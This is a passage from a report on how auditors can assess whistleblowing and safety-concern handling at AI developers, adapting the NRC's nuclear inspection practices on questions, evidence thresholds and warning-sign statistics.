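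Good questions are specific. The NRC's 2026 list includes questions about how managers react when a safety concern delays the schedule, and whether a supervisor has to approve an entry before it goes into the system. An AI developer's auditor could use both almost unchanged. In a focus group, someone who is afraid may not admit it in front of colleagues. The NRC's inspectors give participants a way to contact them privately, and the auditor could add a survey designed so that respondents can deny having given a particular answer.

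### When the figures are enough

Some findings need no further tests because the files show what the developer did. If a launch went ahead while a safety concern about it was open, and neither the case file nor the launch review contains an answer to it, the auditor can write a strong finding from that one case. The same is true if an accused manager investigated the report against him, if a handler gave a reporter's name to someone with no right to it, or if the developer missed a legally required update.

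Severity also affects how many cases she needs. Under the NRC's 2026 procedure, a single failure to record a significant problem can count against a plant, but inspectors look for repeated examples when the problems are less serious. By that standard, she could base a finding on one unanswered concern about a model's ability to help build a weapon, but would need more than one late reply about minor product faults.

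Figures justify a question rather than a finding when the auditor would have to guess at people's motives or at what would have happened otherwise. Examples include a reporting rate outside the benchmark range, a change that chance could easily produce, a high share of anonymous reports, a year without retaliation claims, and a falling substantiation rate, particularly if the board has set a target for it. The NRC gives some example thresholds, such as a jump in allegations that takes a plant to at least double the industry average. AI developers have no published average, so an auditor can't apply that threshold to them.

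The auditor should raise the ten departures among named reporters with the board committee as an urgent question: "Why did these ten people leave, and who outside their management line will find out by the end of next month?"
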